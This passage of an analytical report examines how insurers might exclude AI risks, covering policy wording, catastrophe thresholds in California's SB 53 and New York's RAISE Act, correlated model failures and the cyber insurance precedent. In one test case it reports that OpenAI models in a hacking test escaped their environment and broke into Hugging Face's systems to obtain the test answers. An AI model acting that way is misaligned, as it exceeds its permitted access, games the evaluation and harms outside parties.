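Demand for this cover looks strong in surveys. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, and over 90 percent said they needed cover for AI risks. More than two-thirds were willing to pay at least 10 percent more for it. But respondents were not committing to buy a policy, and few businesses bought pandemic cover when insurers offered it before 2020.

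The broker Marsh has argued against broad AI exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned in October 2026 that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said that AI often changes an existing risk and that nobody will be able to separate AI's role from the other causes of a loss. He was open to the possibility that some AI risks are entirely new to insurance, but was not certain that any are.

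Studer's point about causes is strong, although Marsh earns its money by arranging insurance and so has an interest in keeping policies broad. If most businesses use AI for some part of their work, an insurer can connect AI to many ordinary accidents, and lawyers will have to argue about whether the connection is close enough for an exclusion to apply.

### Reinsurers and the January 2027 renewals

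Treaty reinsurers also take on any silent AI cover in the liability policies they reinsure, unless the treaty excludes it. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re warned in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". It saw a growing gap between what these insurers meant to cover and what their policy wording covered.

CSIS lists reinsurance treaties among the places where insurers and reinsurers are writing new rules for AI. But treaties are private contracts, and as of early December 2026 no standard AI clause appears to have become public for those renewing on January 1, 2027, so it is unclear how many reinsurers are asking for AI exclusions. It is also unclear whether some will instead accept better information about customers' AI use.

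Insurers could respond to a reinsurance exclusion faster than they did in 2002, when they had to get a terrorism form approved first. Many already have an approved AI form and could add it to each policy at renewal.

### Arguments that courts have yet to decide

No court ruling on an AI exclusion appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Carrier Management in July that no leading case showed how judges would read the new wording. She thought the first disputes might involve directors and officers or errors and omissions policies.

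Policyholder Pulse, a law firm's blog for policyholders, sets out several arguments that policyholders can make against AI exclusions. One applies to lawsuits that combine allegations about AI with other allegations. Under American law, a liability insurer must generally defend an entire lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it. If investors accuse directors of exaggerating their company's AI and also of hiding its debts, the insurer may have to pay for the defence against both allegations.

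Policyholders could also argue that an exclusion cannot remove nearly everything the policy promised. This argument would be strongest for a software company whose products all use AI, since Berkley's wording could leave the company's errors and omissions policy covering very little. A plumber who used AI to write one estimate would find it harder to argue that the exclusion had made the whole policy worthless.

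The new exclusions may also help policyholders with claims under older policies. Many general liability policies cover injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the victim sues much later. Someone injured in 2024 might sue in 2027, and the 2024 policy would apply. The policyholder could then argue that insurers would not have needed an AI exclusion in 2026 if their earlier policies had not covered AI.

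Insurers and policyholders could each cite PropertyCasualty360's analysis of the ISO forms. It says the forms clarify that general liability insurance was never meant to cover generative AI, but also that adding one will generally reduce coverage. Both sides could similarly cite ISO's explanation of its 2006 virus exclusion.

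## Whether catastrophic AI can be defined as an excluded peril

ISO's and Berkley's AI exclusions apply to small claims as well as large ones. An insurer that wanted to exclude only AI catastrophes would have to define them, and no standard wording appears to do so yet. An AI catastrophe is harder to define than a nuclear accident or an epidemic, because AI can contribute to almost any kind of loss.

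### What a workable exclusion needs

When they sign the policy, the insurer and the policyholder must both be able to tell which kinds of loss an exclusion covers. Because the insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies, there must also be evidence after a loss to show whether it was excluded. The exclusion must also leave enough cover for the policy to be worth buying.

The nuclear exclusion meets all three needs. Instruments can measure radioactivity, and the measurements may still settle disputes decades later. In 2003 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims of 2,000 people who blamed Three Mile Island for their illnesses, because they had not shown that they received a large enough dose of radiation, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a page from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. And a shop without nuclear cover is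 still insured against ordinary fires and storms.

War and disease have less clear boundaries. Wars are usually easy to recognize, but insurers have lost cases because they could not show that the attacker fell within the exclusion's wording. A laboratory can test for a virus, but the test cannot establish why a government closed a particular restaurant.

AI leaves no comparable trace. A wrong figure in a structural calculation looks the same whether an engineer or a model produced it. CSIS points out that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what customers use the models for, or whether the safety controls customers describe exist. An insurer that did not know these things when it sold the policy will struggle to establish them after a loss.

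According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of the nine criteria that insurers have used for decades to judge whether a new risk is insurable. Nobody knows the maximum possible loss or how often losses will occur, and customers know far more than the insurer. An insurer can exclude a peril without knowing the size or frequency of losses, and may well exclude it because they are unknown. But the gap in knowledge between customer and insurer makes an exclusion harder to apply and cover harder to price.

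### Whether AI is a peril or only a cause

Some insurers, such as QBE, see AI as amplifying existing perils. Faulty wiring starts many fires, but insurers treat the fire as the peril and do not exclude electricity. On this view, if an AI agent overheats a bakery's oven and starts a fire, the peril is still fire, and if a chatbot insults a customer, the claim is still for defamation. An AI exclusion would therefore affect every kind of cover.

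The same objection applied to hacking, which can also cause fires, thefts and lost income that older policies already covered. Insurers still made cyber a separate peril. CSIS describes narrow exclusions in the late 1990s and a separate specialist market in the 2010s, and estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature. War is an older example. A bomb damages a house by blast and fire, but home insurers exclude the damage if it was caused by war.

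The reply shows that insurers can turn an underlying cause into a peril by naming it. But most cyber policies depend on an event, such as unauthorised access, that is abnormal in any business and usually leaves records. A policy that treated every loss involving a computer as a cyber loss would have been almost useless for dividing risks. An AI exclusion also needs to depend on an abnormal event, and there are at least five ways to look for one.

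### By the technology used

The simplest approach is to name a technology, as ISO's forms do with generative AI. This works best with a narrow technical definition. California's SB 53, which requires AI developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, applies to "frontier models". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer can count the operations, and the definition leaves out spam filters and most other everyday software.

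However, the number measures computing power, not danger. SB 53's preamble states that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and a state department must review the definition every year. The same frontier model might also write advertisements for a bakery and help a criminal attack a bank, and an exclusion based on technology would apply to both uses.

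How much cover an AI exclusion removes depends on the words that link the loss to AI. Suppose an engineering firm's staff use AI on 80 percent of their projects, and the firm faces 20 negligence claims over several years. If claims are equally likely on all projects, about 16 will concern projects that used AI. Suppose also that in one of these, the loss was caused by an AI error that no engineer could reasonably have noticed. In three others, the AI made an error that an engineer should have caught. In the remaining 12, the AI's output was correct and the engineers made the mistake.

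| Wording | Claims the insurer could hope to exclude |
|---|---|
| "Arising out of" AI, read very broadly | Up to 16 |
| "Caused by" AI, under English law | Up to 4 |
| "Predominantly caused by" AI | 1, and perhaps some of the other 3 |

The middle row follows from the Wayne Tank rule. If the AI's error and the engineer's failure to check it are both proximate causes, the exclusion generally prevails. California's more generous rule for liability insurance might not help the firm either, since failing to check the drawing is negligent only because an AI made it. In *Partridge*, by contrast, filing down the gun's trigger was negligent whether or not anyone was driving.

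The firm's premium would have to fall substantially to reflect the loss of cover for 16 out of 20 claims. As more of the firm's work involves AI, the "arising out of" wording removes more of its cover, even if AI makes no more mistakes than before.

### By action outside instructions

An exclusion could instead apply only when an AI system does something that nobody told it to do. This definition comes closest to what is new about AI, since a fire or a virus cannot choose a target. It would also leave ordinary office use covered and give companies a reason to supervise their AI agents.

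An insurer could borrow wording from SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. The definition also includes cases where a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a serious crime if a human had done it.

Instructions to an AI agent are usually broad, which makes it hard to define when the agent has exceeded them. If a company tells an agent to cut its cloud computing bill and the agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records, it has followed the instruction in one sense and gone far beyond it in another. Supervision is also hard to define. A manager who clicks "approve" 500 times a day has technically authorised every action, so the policyholder would say that a person was in control.

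This boundary also misses disasters in which the AI does what its user asks, such as helping a terrorist design a weapon.

### By the size of the loss

A minimum loss size would leave small claims covered and give insurer and policyholder a number to check. New York and California have settled on one. On March 27, 2026, New York's governor signed amendments that align the state's RAISE Act with California's SB 53, effective January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

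| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | More than 50 people | More than 50 people |
| Damage to or loss of property | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Number of people in an earlier version | More than 100 | 100 or more |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

Both laws require a single incident to cause harm that exceeds at least one of the two numbers. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without supervision; or the model's escape from human control.

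The figure of 50 people has no special scientific basis. A California State Assembly committee analysis puts the threshold in an earlier draft at more than 100 people, and TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports a similar figure for New York's original bill. New York also relaxed its causal test. The earlier bill covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The test now requires only that the model would "materially contribute" to the harm.

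An insurer would have to adapt the definition before using it in a policy. Both laws define a foreseeable risk so that developers can plan for it, but an exclusion has to describe something that has already happened. The insurer would also have to decide which losses count towards the $1 billion. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, "property" includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. It is less clear whether a business's lost income counts.

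A size threshold has two further weaknesses. A policyholder with a $2 million loss might have to wait months to learn whether it is covered, because the insurer pays in full if everyone else's losses come to $990 million and nothing if they come to $1.01 billion. The threshold also measures harm to the public, while an insurer is concerned with the losses that accumulate across its own policies. An event that costs $800 million in total could ruin a small insurer whose customers suffered most of the losses, yet the exclusion would not apply.

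### By a fault that many policyholders share

Some cyber insurers are discussing an exclusion for the failure of one AI model at many organisations. This exclusion fits the reason for excluding catastrophes better than the other approaches do. CSIS warns that such a failure could lead to thousands of claims from otherwise unrelated policyholders, and that the losses would resemble those from terrorism or a pandemic more than ordinary liability losses.

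The evidence should also be better. If thousands of companies report the same malfunction within hours of an update, the model is an obvious candidate for the cause, and its developer will probably have to explain what went wrong.

An exclusion for losses from a shared fault in an AI model would need a minimum size. Businesses increasingly depend on a few models, so almost any serious fault in one of them is shared. Without a minimum, the exclusion could apply to an error that cost 10,000 firms $500 each. Deciding when two failures share a fault would also be difficult. Two law firms might use the same model and both file invented court citations, but one might have ignored the developer's warnings while the other had checked everything except one footnote. Their insurers could call this a single fault in the model, and the firms could call it two separate acts of negligence.

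### By official certification

The policy could leave the decision to a public official, as the federal terrorism programme does. One decision would then bind every insurer and policyholder. American nuclear law has used this approach since the 1960s. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", defendants lose certain defences, but the people harmed must still prove their injury, its cause and its cost.

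The test, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*, has two parts, and an accident must meet both:

- **Substantial release.** Someone outside the site could have received more than a set dose, such as 20 rem to the whole body, or at least 100 square metres of land outside the site is contaminated above set levels.
- **Substantial damage.** Radiation or another nuclear hazard kills five people outside the site or puts them in hospital within 30 days, or causes enough financial damage. A total of $5 million is enough, as is $2.5 million for any one person.

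Three Mile Island did not qualify. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) found that even its upper estimates of people's doses were generally about a tenth of the required levels. The highest dose anyone actually received was probably about 75 millirem, less than 1/260 of the required 20 rem. Because the accident failed this part of the test, the commission made no finding on damage.

Insurers nevertheless paid more than $70 million after Three Mile Island, mostly because of the evacuation, according to *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (Travers, 2000). Congress had imagined a sudden, large release of radiation, but little escaped. The commission noted that a worse accident could cause a widespread evacuation and still not meet the test.

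The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also took more than a year to reach its decision, although it explained that objective tests were supposed to let it decide soon after an accident. It announced its review in July 1979, nearly four months after the accident, then appointed a staff panel, held a hearing, and published its decision in April 1980.

The campaign group Public Citizen asked for new criteria in July 1979. In 1985 the commission proposed three sets, two of which would have lowered the whole-body dose from 20 rem to 5. Commenters did not agree on any of them, and in 2000 Travers, a senior official at the commission, advised keeping the old test. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* reported that the group had finally received a refusal.

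A test for AI catastrophe written before the first one could also describe the wrong kind of event. Certifying an AI catastrophe under an exclusion would take away victims' insurance, whereas declaring an extraordinary nuclear occurrence helps victims. Officials would therefore be under great pressure not to certify. The Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism, even though certification can release federal money. Certification would be more realistic if it also opened a government backstop.

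No official has this job for AI. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and, from January, to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurers. That office would be a natural place to build the expertise. But the reports are exempt from public records laws, and the annual summaries will be anonymous, so an insurer could not use them to prove that an exclusion applied.

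### Four test cases

Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice to make and release a dangerous pathogen, and the authorities close businesses across a region. Virus and communicable disease exclusions in commercial property policies would already rule out coverage for most of the lost income, and terrorism exclusions might apply too. Life and health insurers would still have to pay claims. An AI exclusion would matter most for the model's developer, whose liability policies may not exclude disease.

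Hackers might use AI agents to shut down a regional power grid for two weeks. If a state directed them, the exclusions that Lloyd's requires in cyber policies would probably apply, as would ordinary war exclusions if the attack was part of a war. If the hackers were criminals working for themselves, neither would apply, though some cyber policies separately exclude infrastructure failures.

If a developer's flawed update caused AI tools at 10,000 firms to approve payments they should have refused, and each firm lost $200,000, the total loss would be $2 billion. No disease, war or hacker would be involved. A property policy would usually require physical damage and may also exclude computer malfunctions. A cyber policy that requires a security breach would not pay either. Much of this loss could be uninsured even without an AI exclusion.

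**The Hugging Face intrusion.** In July 2026, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack, and it had deliberately weakened their usual refusals. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain the answers to the test. Cyber policies normally cover intrusions, and no state directed this one, so the war and state-attack exclusions would not apply. But if Hugging Face had sued OpenAI, a cyber exclusion in one of OpenAI's non-cyber liability policies might have applied.

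The table shows how each boundary applies to the four cases. The certification entries hold if the official uses SB 53's full definition and requires the harm to have happened.

| Boundary | Pathogen release | Attack on a power grid | Faulty update | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology used | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action outside instructions | No | No, if hackers chose the target | No | Arguable |
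| Size of loss | Probably | Probably | Yes, if lost money counts | No |
| Shared fault | No | No | Yes | No |
| Certification | Probably | Only if the agents had no meaningful supervision | No | No |

Only the technology boundary applies in every case, but it would also apply to the bakery's advertisements. The faulty update costs twice SB 53's dollar threshold but falls outside the law's definition because the model did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or escape control. An insurer that used that definition for its exclusion would have to pay for the event most likely to affect thousands of its customers at once.

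The intrusion into Hugging Face shows how hard it is to apply a criterion based on instructions. OpenAI had told the models to find ways into computer systems, though nobody told them to attack another company, and it described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. An insurer could argue that the models exceeded their instructions, and OpenAI could reply that they pursued an assigned goal in an unexpected place.

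SB 53 might not treat the intrusion as a critical safety incident. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could dispute whether the exception applied.

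### Proving what a model did

Hugging Face had good records of the attack. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) counts about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days. From this evidence the company could tell that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but when it disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it described the model as "still not known" (Willison, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, 2026). OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

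An insurer could therefore have applied an exclusion for any AI using the victim's records alone, but an exclusion for only frontier models would have required information that OpenAI held. OpenAI came forward, but a criminal running a freely downloadable model on a private computer would not, and the insurer might never identify the model.

Even OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. An insurer handling a $300,000 claim could not afford a similar investigation.

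Identifying the model involved also does not show that it caused the loss. Dubach separates what the models did from what the surrounding systems allowed them to do. In this case, the possible causes include the models' actions, OpenAI's decision to weaken their refusals, and security flaws at both companies. An English court could find several proximate causes and apply an AI exclusion, but under a predominant-cause test, whether the exclusion applies would be much more open to dispute.

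Bad advice from an AI model may leave less evidence than hacking, which leaves a sequence of actions to reconstruct. A model can give different answers to the same question, and its developer may have replaced it by the time anyone sues. An insurer could require customers to keep records of important AI outputs. Those records would help prove what the model wrote, but not whether the recipient would have made the same mistake without the advice.

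### A narrow exclusion

If the purpose is to limit accumulation, the best starting point is a shared fault combined with a minimum size. Such an exclusion might read:

> This policy does not cover loss predominantly caused by a shared AI failure. A shared AI failure occurs when one version of an AI model malfunctions, or acts without any person's instruction or approval, and within 30 days directly causes more than $1 billion of financial loss to at least 1,000 separately owned organisations. The insurer must prove that a shared AI failure has occurred. The policy still covers any resulting fire or explosion.

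Requiring AI to be the predominant cause protects the engineering firm from losing cover just because its staff used AI somewhere in a project. The minimum of 1,000 organisations leaves ordinary malfunctions covered, and the clause's last sentence works like the write-back in the nuclear clause. Counting financial loss avoids the argument over whether lost income is property. The clause still refers to AI without defining it, but a loose definition would do less harm here because the other conditions keep most everyday losses outside the exclusion.

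The clause would apply to the faulty update and to an agent that spread on its own through thousands of companies. It would not apply to the intrusion into Hugging Face, which harmed too few organisations, or to the pathogen and power grid cases, in which the models did what their users wanted. For those two cases, insurers would have to rely on their disease, war and cyber exclusions.

The sharp threshold would still have the odd effect of ending cover when customers need it more. Suppose one insurer covers 2,000 of the 10,000 firms hit by the faulty update. If each firm lost $90,000, the total would be $900 million and the insurer would owe $180 million. If each lost $200,000, the total would be $2 billion, which is over the threshold, and the insurer would owe nothing.

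A proportional limit would work better. If total losses exceeded $1 billion, each insurer could pay only a fraction of each claim, equal to $1 billion divided by the total loss. In the $2 billion event, that fraction would be half, so each firm would receive $100,000 and the insurer would owe $200 million. An insurer whose customers suffered a fifth of the losses would never owe more than $200 million, however large the event. An independent party would have to estimate the total loss, and policyholders might receive only part of their money until the estimate was final.

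The most serious gap is an attack by criminals who use AI to disable thousands of companies at once. This clause would not apply because the model has not malfunctioned and is following human instructions, and the exclusions for state-backed attacks would not apply because the attackers are criminals. Removing the words about malfunction and instructions would close the gap, but it would also remove cover for large criminal cyberattacks, which is one of the main reasons businesses buy cyber insurance.

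## Whether AI is following the same path out of private cover

The exclusions for nuclear accidents, war and pandemics suggest an argument about AI:

1. Insurers remove a peril from standard policies if it can strike most of their policyholders at once.
2. AI can strike most policyholders at once, because many businesses depend on a few models.
3. Insurers have already begun to exclude AI.
4. Catastrophic AI will therefore leave private cover.

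The precedents better support a weaker conclusion, that ordinary policies will stop covering catastrophic AI losses. Ordinary policies exclude reactor accidents and attacks on ships, but private insurers still cover the first through a pool and the second through a specialist market. Life insurers kept covering pandemics, which is an exception to the opening statement. Even the weaker conclusion depends on how closely AI losses are correlated and on what insurers do after they exclude them.

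### How one fault could reach thousands of businesses

Policy limits explain why Kalinich, the Aon executive, worried about one mistake that becomes 10,000 losses. A single huge claim is less of a threat because the limit caps it, whereas 10,000 smaller claims can each reach a separate limit.

*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a study by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that identifies two ways AI losses could spread. Concentration means many businesses rely on the same provider or model, so one failure affects them all. Correlation means separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic. A company that buys from two AI developers reduces its concentration but may still be exposed to correlation. The study drew on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives, so it mostly reflects one insurer's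 view.

Tests of language models support the concern about correlation. Two models that erred at random on a question with three wrong answers would choose the same one a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one dataset, pairs of models agreed 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

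*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) is weaker evidence than it looks. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect match. But it measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which tends to be negative when an event happens and positive when it doesn't, whoever makes the forecast. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked probabilities at random would have errors correlated at about 0.75.

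### The case that variety limits the damage

A shared wrong answer leads to many insured losses only if many customers ask similar questions and act on the answers. A law firm and a hospital may use the same model for different work, run different versions of it, add their own instructions and data, and have staff who catch some mistakes. Choosing dissimilar models should also reduce shared failures, because *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that the degree of difference between two models predicts how often they fail together.

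This argument is fairly strong for bad advice but much weaker for a faulty update, a security flaw or an outage at the provider, which can affect customers whatever they use the model for.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each would lose $100,000 if its AI model developed a serious fault. Each model has a 1 percent chance of such a fault in any year. The insurer's expected cost is $10 million a year however the customers choose their models, but the chance of a $1 billion loss varies enormously:

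| Models the customers use | Chance that all 10,000 lose money in a year |
|---|---|
| One model | 1 in 100 |
| Five models in equal numbers, with independent faults | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five models in equal numbers, with a fifth of each model's faults common to all five | About 1 in 500 |

Variety among AI systems helps a great deal, but most of the benefit is lost if the systems have even a modest share of their faults in common. Nobody has measured that share for faults that cause insured losses, and error rates on exam questions are a poor substitute.

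### The CrowdStrike outage

A shared fault in ordinary software has already tested insurers. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million devices. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion, or roughly 3 to 10 percent of a year's cyber premiums worldwide. It thought the outage could be the largest single loss in the 20-year history of affirmative cyber insurance.

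Insurers absorbed the loss from the CrowdStrike outage. Beazley, a major cyber insurer, said within days that it did not plan to change its financial guidance, according to Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024). A year later, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reported that people in the industry described the financial effect as negligible but called the outage a "close call".

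The bill was small partly because many businesses recovered quickly. Cyber policies typically pay for lost income only if an outage outlasts a waiting period of four to 12 hours. According to Insurance Business' *CrowdStrike outage*, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter believed that many organisations fixed the problem within that time and that the outage affected fewer than 1 percent of companies with cyber insurance. Much of the damage was also uninsured. Fortune (2024) put the damage to Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion, while the insurer Parametrix expected insurers to pay $540 million to $1.08 billion of it, or 10 to 20 percent.

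Waiting periods help insurers much less in a long outage. Suppose a business loses $50,000 an hour and its policy pays only for time beyond the first eight hours. A 10-hour outage costs the insurer $100,000. A three-day outage lasts about seven times as long but costs the insurer $3.2 million, which is 32 times as much.

The CrowdStrike outage shows that a shared fault does not always drive insurers out of a market, at least when engineers can fix it within hours. An AI model that gives wrong answers could be harder to handle, because people might rely on a plausible wrong answer for months, whereas they notice a blank screen at once. Liability policies also have no waiting period to filter out the resulting claims.

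### Cyber insurance as a rival precedent

Insurers have begun to exclude AI, but this does not show that they are abandoning it, because they also excluded cyber losses and then sold cyber insurance. CSIS calls cyber the dominant comparison within the industry.

Insurers wrote the first cyber policies in the late 1990s, with narrow cover and very low limits. Through the 2000s and 2010s, ISO introduced exclusions that removed losses involving electronic data from general liability policies, and a specialist market grew. Major breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers claims data they could use to set prices. By 2024 cyber premiums had reached nearly $15 billion worldwide, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025).

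The earliest cyber policies came before many of the cyber exclusions, and the two developed together over about 20 years. AI insurance has started in a similar way. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when an AI model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. ISO's AI exclusions took effect about eight years later.

Lyons expects AI to repeat the cyber pattern, but faster. CSIS cites two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They noted that existing policies already pay some AI claims and expect a dedicated market to develop.

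In Intelligent Insurer's *Insurers risk ‘silent AI’ without exposure visibility*, Raphael Troitzsch of the consulting firm BCG suggests that insurers build that market without years of claims data by starting with specific perils and fixed limits, and widening the cover as they learn. He thinks accumulation is manageable if insurers can see where it is building up. That is hard at present because insurers often do not know which models their customers use.

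### Why the cyber method may not work twice

Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* argues that AI is harder to separate from other risks than cyber was. Chubb, like QBE, sees AI as "a risk multiplier, not a standalone peril". On that view, a separate AI policy would overlap with almost every other policy a business holds.

Competition may also slow the exclusions. Insurance Insider reports that liability insurers are reluctant to exclude AI because their market is softening, meaning that customers can bargain for lower prices and broader terms.

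Insurers also cannot simply reuse what they learned from cyber. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that the researcher Erin Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. Kenneally found that no standard cybersecurity measure would have helped in 329 of them (92 percent). For example, a strong password does not stop a lawyer from filing a citation that a chatbot invented. Kenneally's company aims to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI, so it benefits if they think their current methods are inadequate. Publicly reported incidents may also differ from those that lead to claims.

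CSIS adds that the cyber insurance market developed too slowly to be a useful template, since an AI market that started now and grew at the same speed would mature around 2046. It also argues, less convincingly, that cyber differs from AI because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software, whereas a fault in a shared AI model could affect thousands of businesses. But NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage both hit many companies at once, and CSIS itself uses CrowdStrike to illustrate what a faulty AI model might do.

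Even if an AI insurance market grows, it may not make AI safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, which CSIS summarises, that cyber insurance did little to improve security. Insurers competed on price and coverage, and their security requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced. By reimbursing ransom payments, they arguably helped to finance the criminals. CSIS accepts this finding, but also says in the same paper that cyber insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice.

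Cyber insurance is also a weak precedent for covering catastrophes. Cyber insurers built a market for everyday breaches, but since 2023 Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. AI insurers could likewise cover a chatbot's bad advice but exclude the failure of a widely used model, which would still leave catastrophic AI risk outside most private cover.

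### Reactors and AI models

Nuclear power differs from AI in ways that made the nuclear exclusion much easier to adopt. CSIS notes that the Price-Anderson Act covers roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, under one federal regulator, and that an accident happens in one place. Businesses, by contrast, have built AI into millions of processes across the economy. These businesses share no regulator, and one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of them.

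Nuclear insurers send specialist engineers to inspect each reactor, but no insurer could inspect every office that uses a language model. Few businesses needed the cover for reactor accidents that insurers excluded in 1957, whereas a broad AI exclusion could affect nearly every business customer. The nuclear exclusion also came with a pool that took on the excluded risk, and no comparable pool exists for AI.

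Trout's plan for compulsory insurance would narrow the gap by treating frontier AI developers like reactor operators. These developers are few and usually best placed to prevent a serious fault in a model. Making the developer alone liable would also keep one event from triggering the liability policies of thousands of its customers.

Trout describes a nuclear precedent for the idea of a mutual insurer owned by AI developers. American nuclear utilities own a mutual insurer that requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares safety advice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

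At present, however, AI developers' standard contracts generally leave customers with most of the liability, and Insurance Insider reports that early court rulings have also gone against the businesses using AI rather than its developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, insurers that a company owns to cover itself. A captive leaves much of the risk with its parent and gives no outsider a reason to check how carefully the parent behaves. In a later paper, Trout accepts that developers are unlikely to form a specialised insurer unless the law requires it, and proposes barring them from relying on captives alone.

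The comparison with reactor operators also has limits that a law could not easily remove. A utility controls its reactor, but a developer may have little control over how a customer uses its model, and none over a copy that anyone can download. A customer that lets an AI agent make payments without checks contributes to any resulting loss, and might take less care if only the developer could be liable.

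OpenAI has reportedly bought roughly $300 million of insurance, which would also cover at most 15 percent of the $2 billion loss in the earlier example of a faulty update.

### What to look for in the next renewals

The table sets out what each view implies for the January 2027 reinsurance renewals and the policy renewals that follow.

| What to check | Catastrophic AI is leaving private cover | AI is repeating the cyber pattern | AI is staying in ordinary policies |
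|---|---|---|---|
| Reinsurance treaties | Most exclude AI, and few reinsurers sell the cover separately | General treaties exclude AI, but reinsurers support specialist AI insurers | Reinsurers ask about AI use but rarely exclude it |
| General liability policies | Most exclude AI | Many exclude AI, and brokers offer a separate AI policy | Few exclude AI |
| Largest limits on specialist AI policies | Stay at $25 million to $50 million, or fall | Rise well above $50 million | Matter little, because few businesses need these policies |
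| Failure of one model at many businesses | Specialist policies exclude it too | Specialist policies cover it, perhaps up to a total limit | Ordinary policies cover it without naming it |

The last row is the best test of whether insurers are abandoning catastrophic AI in particular, because exclusions in general liability policies could spread widely under either of the first two views. CSIS reports that ISO's parent company, Verisk, confirmed in July 2026 that it was considering exclusions for AI agents. An exclusion limited to large shared failures would suggest that insurers are worried about accumulation, while one that applied to every mistake by an agent would look more like the existing AI exclusions.

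The Zurich study lists rising premiums, lower limits, additional exclusions and tougher documentation requirements as possible early signs that a risk is becoming uninsurable. Tougher documentation requirements are ambiguous, because an insurer may ask for more records when it is preparing either to sell cover or to withdraw it. Exclusions would be stronger evidence of alarm if they spread while insurers were competing hard for customers than if they spread while cover was scarce. A renewal season with few exclusions might only mean that insurers were afraid of losing business.

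Saini reported that in October Marsh's chief executive described AI claims as "very limited" so far. A large loss could change any of these trends abruptly, as the September 11 attacks did for terrorism cover.
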